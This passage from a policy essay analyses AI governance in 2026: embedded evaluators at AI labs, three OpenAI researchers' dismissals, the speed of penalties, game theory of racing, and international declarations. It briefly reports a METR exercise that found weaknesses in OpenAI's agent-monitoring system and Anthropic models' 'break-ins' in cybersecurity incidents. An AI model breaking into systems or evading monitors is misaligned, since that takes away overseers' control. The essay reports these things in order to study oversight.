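Those limits are tight. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts the team but is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors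 can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI decides whether they can see more. They may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. Transluce writes that this access is "not comparable" to employee-like access.

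Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme may well satisfy the White House commitment but not Altman's pledge. That seems fair, but one part of the agreement is better than the criticism suggests. Transluce can take a dispute to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the full, unredacted report. The committee can halt a release, and evaluators rarely report to anyone with that kind of power.

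### What access has revealed

METR's 2026 reviews are the best evidence on whether this kind of inspection works. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which let METR test its most capable internal models.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with Anthropic's argument for it, which relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but METR's own tests and the model's public record made the risk look very low.

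Preparing for an inspection can reveal problems before the inspectors start. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found only three of the four break-ins by its models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the fourth in transcripts the search had missed, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

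In October METR turned to misalignment with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

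Two days later METR published the results of an exercise in which researchers spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. They found several weaknesses, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). When the exercise began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. It has since started to do so without the threat of a penalty, perhaps because the fix was cheap and the flaw was embarrassing.

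The November assessment of Anthropic was a harder test because it concerned the speed of the company's progress, which is a valuable secret. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that in the private version, Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

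But the public cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The earlier reviews had needed few important redactions. Deeper access seems to let evaluators understand more but publish less of what they find. A second evaluator with the same access could check the first evaluator's work without making anything public.

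METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July. METR could publish that opinion but had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, some of its staff are friends with people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. A bank, by contrast, cannot withdraw its supervisor's access. Gyges is right that METR lacks authority but too dismissive of its work, which has exposed mistakes that the companies had missed or understated. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions.

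A law would at least make inspection harder to cancel. Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law that will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028. The developers will have to publish summaries, but they will still choose and pay the auditors.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Inspectors also need employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported that OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety.

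Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three disclosed. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who passes on secrets carelessly, even to an evaluator it has invited. But other employees saw three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving an evaluator, and some will probably tell the next evaluator less.

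The approved list in Apollo's agreement clarifies whom staff may talk to, but OpenAI controls the list. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation but include no comparable protection for employees. A better agreement would let any employee speak to an embedded evaluator about safety, bind the evaluator to secrecy, and send disputes about leaks to someone outside the company's management.

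### Which penalties arrive in time

An inspector's finding is only as useful as the response to it. The available penalties differ widely in how fast they work:

| Penalty | Who can impose it | Time until it hurts | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical public report | An evaluator, within the company's redactions | Days to weeks | The evaluator may lose access |
| Fine | A regulator or court | Months to years | A rich company can pay it |
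| Order to withdraw a model | The developer's home government | Hours to days | Customers lose the model too; published weights stay out |
| Loss of cloud computing | A cloud company or its government | Hours to days | Does not reach a developer's own data centres |
| No new chips | Countries and companies in the supply chain | Months to years | Lost sales; encourages rival chipmakers |
| Trade sanctions | Governments, alone or together | Months to years | Harms both economies |
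| Sabotage or military attack | A country with the means | Hours to weeks | Retaliation, possibly war |

Fines are probably too small to deter the largest developers. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for makers of general-purpose models, which is about eleven days' sales. If a company has a 50% chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most five or six days' sales. A developer that gains a month's lead by skipping a test might accept that, though losing the US market would hurt it far more.

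Governments can punish a company within a day, as the Commerce Department showed in June. The quick penalties against another country are sabotage and attack, and the safer ones take months or years. That delay is worse for AI than it was for plutonium. If Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, a dispute as long as the one with North Korea would end too late for a penalty to matter.

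Parties can save time by agreeing on the penalty in advance and letting it take effect by default. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did this with UN sanctions. If a party complained of a serious breach, the sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. The veto, which had protected North Korea, could therefore help to impose the penalty. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China refused to recognise the result, however, which weakened the sanctions in practice.

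Belfield's chip agreement could work the same way. If a country's certificate expired every year unless the agency renewed it, a deadlock would stop deliveries of new chips to that country. Kill switches and expiring chip licences could stop the country's existing chips sooner, if they worked against a government that had seized the data centre.

The United States would be the hardest country to punish. Its allies have some leverage, because the Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips and Taiwan makes most of the chips. They could refuse to supply an American project that broke its promises. But they would lose their biggest customer, and the project could keep using the chips it already had.

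## Why governments and companies would join

The threat of penalties can hold a country to an agreement only after it has joined. The United States would be the hardest country to punish, and it also has the least obvious reason to join, since it is already ahead in AI. Whether it could want the same agreement as its rivals depends partly on what each side expects to gain by racing.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

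Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. As a result, none of them cooperate, although they would all be better off if they all did.

Landemore and Tang think the race is closer to a stag hunt, a game that takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes and the others go hungry. They would all rather have the stag, so they chase hares only if they doubt one another. For Landemore and Tang, the stag is a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the lead that a company or country gets by racing on.

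American AI companies are racing one another, while the United States races China. Both races can be seen as stag hunts, in which each party does best if all cooperate but loses out if it cooperates alone. The two are linked because the main argument that companies and officials use against binding rules is that China would win if America slowed down. Ending the international race would therefore also weaken the case for the domestic one.

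The distinction matters because players in a stag hunt need only enough assurance about the others, while players in a prisoner's dilemma need a penalty. Say that slowing down together is worth 4 to each developer, racing is worth 3 whatever the others do, and slowing down while somebody else races is worth 0. If P is the chance that all its rivals hold back, a developer should slow down when

4P > 3, or P > 0.75

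If four rivals decide independently, each must be about 93% likely to hold back for there to be a 75% chance that all four do (0.93^4 ≈ 0.75). A developer that thought each rival was 90% likely to hold back would still race, because the chance that all four would hold back is only 66%.

This would be easier if the rivals decided together, since a developer would then need only 75% confidence in the group. A public statement can help them do that. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate.

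Early warning would also help. If an inspector caught a cheating rival early enough for the developer to resume racing and get 2 instead of 0, slowing down would be worth 4P + 2(1 − P). The developer would then need only 50% confidence that all its rivals would hold back, or 84% confidence in each of the four. Evaluators inside the companies could therefore help even if they had no power to punish.

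The calculation changes if a developer gains more from racing than from a joint slowdown. In the last row below, a developer that races while the others hold back gets a long lead worth 5.

| What the developer does | All the others slow down | At least one other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Races, in the stag hunt | 3 | 3 |
| Races, in the prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 |

Racing now has the higher payoff in both columns, so no amount of trust will make a developer slow down. A penalty that lowered a racer's payoff by 1.5 on average would restore the 75% threshold. If inspectors caught cheating only half the time, the penalty would have to be 3.

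Whether a developer would rather race or join a slowdown depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is. If winning is worth 6 and a disaster is worth 0, racing is worth 3 to a developer who expects a disaster half the time, but 5.4 to one who puts the chance at 10%. If a slowdown that everybody respected is worth 4, anyone who puts the chance of disaster below a third would still rather race. Landemore and Tang assume that a temporary lead "might ruin everyone, the leader included". The US government doesn't talk as if it believes this. Its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September that rapid progress was no reason to press the pause button, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. If he meant it, more trust in China would do little to persuade the US to join a slowdown, but evidence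 of the danger might.

How much a promise to slow down can be trusted also depends on the game. In the stag hunt above, a developer that intends to race gets 3 whether the others race or slow down, so it has no reason to mislead them. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gains 2 by persuading them all to slow down, so it would promise to slow down whatever it planned to do. This makes it hard to interpret Dario Amodei's and Sam Altman's calls for a slower pace in September, or Elon Musk's reply that "Dario is right". Anthropic was still moving fast in October, by METR's estimate, but that doesn't settle which game the companies are in, because a company that didn't trust its rivals would keep going in either one.

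### What would bring in the United States

Partners could offer the United States money, people and a secure supply of chips. Money is probably the weakest of these. If the leading compute cluster costs about $21 billion in 2028, partners who paid for 48% of it, as in Forethought's AGI project, would save the United States about $10 billion. But American companies can raise money from investors who ask for much less control, as Anthropic did in November.

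Foreign talent is worth more, but the United States can get most of it by issuing visas. An agreement could make that supply more dependable. A company that relies on foreign researchers might welcome a treaty that protected those researchers from another ban like the one that affected Anthropic's staff in June.

Chips are the best thing partners can offer the United States, because it can't quickly replace Taiwan's factories or the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. Partners could guarantee deliveries and give a joint project priority. But these suppliers already want to sell to their biggest customer, so a guarantee would add most in a quarrel between allies. It would add much less in a war over Taiwan, when the factories might not be able to deliver anything.

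There is still a strong argument that the leading country gains little by sharing control. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI compute, its companies already sell to the allies, and its government can cut off foreign users overnight. Intelsat is a misleading precedent here. Each country that joined made the American satellites more useful, because an international telephone call needs somebody at the other end, whereas a frontier model works just as well without a foreign partner.

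The leader's restraint matters most, but a lead also raises the amount of trust it needs before slowing down. If racing is worth 3.8 to the leader instead of 3, the leader should slow down only if it is at least 95% sure that everyone else will. With four rivals that decide independently, it must be about 99% sure of each one. A follower for whom racing is worth only 2 needs to be 50% sure.

However, the United States can't get China to hold back just by spending money or building more itself. If American leaders came to think racing was very dangerous, China's restraint would be a much better reason to share control than anything the allies could contribute. A shrinking lead would also make sharing control more attractive, because a country that expects others to catch up can get better terms now than later.

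If withholding chips would hurt the suppliers too much, other governments with large markets could instead put pressure on a country that stayed out by barring their hospitals, banks and ministries from buying its models. This is another stag hunt, because a country that imposed such a ban alone would mostly deprive itself of good models. Each would therefore want to know that the others would keep to the ban.

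The allies' need for access weakens their bargaining position. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the June export controls and the US government's early access to new models are moving decisions about access out of open politics and into national security. A country that fears a sudden cut-off would have good reason to join almost any arrangement that guaranteed access, even one in which it had very little say.

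### What China would need

China sounds keener on international rules than the United States does. At the Security Council in September, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for more cooperation and equal attention to development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) contrasts China's call for shared global governance with the American rejection of international controls. This position is easy for China to take because it is behind and has less to lose from a slowdown. But China signed neither of the declarations that other governments produced that autumn.

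China would almost certainly want equal standing with the United States. In May, OpenAI backed a governance body that the United States would lead and China would join as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg. China seems unlikely to accept that junior position. The draft superintelligence treaty is more realistic on this point because its council would start with the two countries deciding by consensus.

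China would also want to avoid freezing the American lead. The United States has about five times as much AI compute as China, and if both halved theirs, the ratio would stay the same. An equal limit on the largest training run would be fairer to China, and fewer restrictions on buying American chips would help it even more. But the United States would regret selling those chips if the agreement collapsed. It could reduce that risk by selling them in instalments, for use only in data centres that inspectors can visit.

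China would need proof that American companies had slowed down, including on models they use only internally. It would also need to keep inspectors from spying on its own developers, a worry that helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. The United States would want the same proof from China. Each side could go first on something small.

As a possible starting point, Amodei proposed to the Security Council narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for checking what frontier models can do (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Neither country would fall behind in AI by accepting such a ban. It would give their inspectors some practice, though it would not show that either country would give up something it wanted.

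### What governments and companies signed in 2026

None of the main international initiatives of 2026 had transferred control over a frontier model by early December.

| Initiative | Who signed | Who stayed out | What is binding | Control transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | 1,386 employees of AI companies by November | Only employees could sign | Nothing | None |
| Altman's US-led forum, July | Nobody; it is a proposal | No membership yet | Nothing | None |
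| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission | At first the US, China, Britain, France, Japan and India | Nothing | None |
| UN Security Council meeting, 23 September | Nothing to sign | The US took part but opposed a pause | No decision reported | None |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | The US, China, Google and Meta | Public promises, with no penalties | None |
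| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Nobody yet | No text to sign yet | Nothing | None |

The employees who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the means to slow down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter's website listed 1,171 signatories in late July. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter almost at once, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The companies' involvement makes the letter better evidence of what they would accept and weaker evidence that their staff independently demanded a way to slow down.

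Altman's forum offers the clearest incentive to join. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that governments, independent experts and others would set standards, and that the technology would be available to countries and companies "that participate and follow the rules". That access would reward parties behind the frontier for their restraint, but it would do much less for OpenAI or the US government, which already have the technology. Altman also wrote that the forum could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs", but did not say how it would enforce its rules. Analysts at the Brookings Institution argued that the G7 should accept the companies' help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

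The leaders of Norway and Finland started the Call for Control. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the text and the first list of signatories. By the next day the number of countries had risen to 21, but many of the biggest AI powers were missing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The signatories want mandatory testing before release. They also want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene countries when AI reaches certain capabilities. Convening countries is useful in an emergency, but it doesn't stop a training run. The Netherlands, one of the first signatories, could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, but the text does not mention this kind of pressure.

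Two days later the Security Council, chaired by France, discussed AI. The Council is the only body in the table that could bind countries that disagree, but five of its members have a veto, and at least two of those held positions far from the others'. The United States opposed a pause. Russia wanted each country to decide on its own controls. It also wanted any international talks to be between governments and to proceed by consensus, which would leave little room for the companies and experts Altman wants in his forum.

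The Council did hear from outsiders at the meeting. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, and Altman made a similar request. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, had reported that both companies were expected to brief the Council. But no Chinese company seems to have spoken, since the four invited speakers 尚 and 谭 name were Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

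The Paris Declaration went further, because companies signed it alongside governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta, which had signed the White House commitment in September.

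The developers promised to set up ways to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". This matters because several other plans cover only public release. But each developer controls its own shutdown process and decides when to use it. The promise to support outside evaluation is also weak, since it applies "where appropriate" and has to fit existing arrangements. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could help inspectors if employees trusted the channels.

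*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak, and that the signatories had set no shared limits on risk. Without such limits, a developer can't tell whether a rival has broken its commitment, so the declaration offers little of the assurance that cooperation in a stag hunt requires. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, which at least suggests that the US government wanted to hear them.

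Britain hopes to do better through the G20, whose members include the United States, China and India. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. Its four parts would be human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Chatham House, 2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China, which neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Declaration secured.

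Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Smaller governments that can't test frontier models themselves would have good reason to accept. Even the United States might benefit, because its own testing centre has a much smaller budget. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could keep anything stronger out of the text. The first of Burnham's four points is that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". The compact would transfer some control only if the G20 agreed that somebody other than the developer and its home government could step in.
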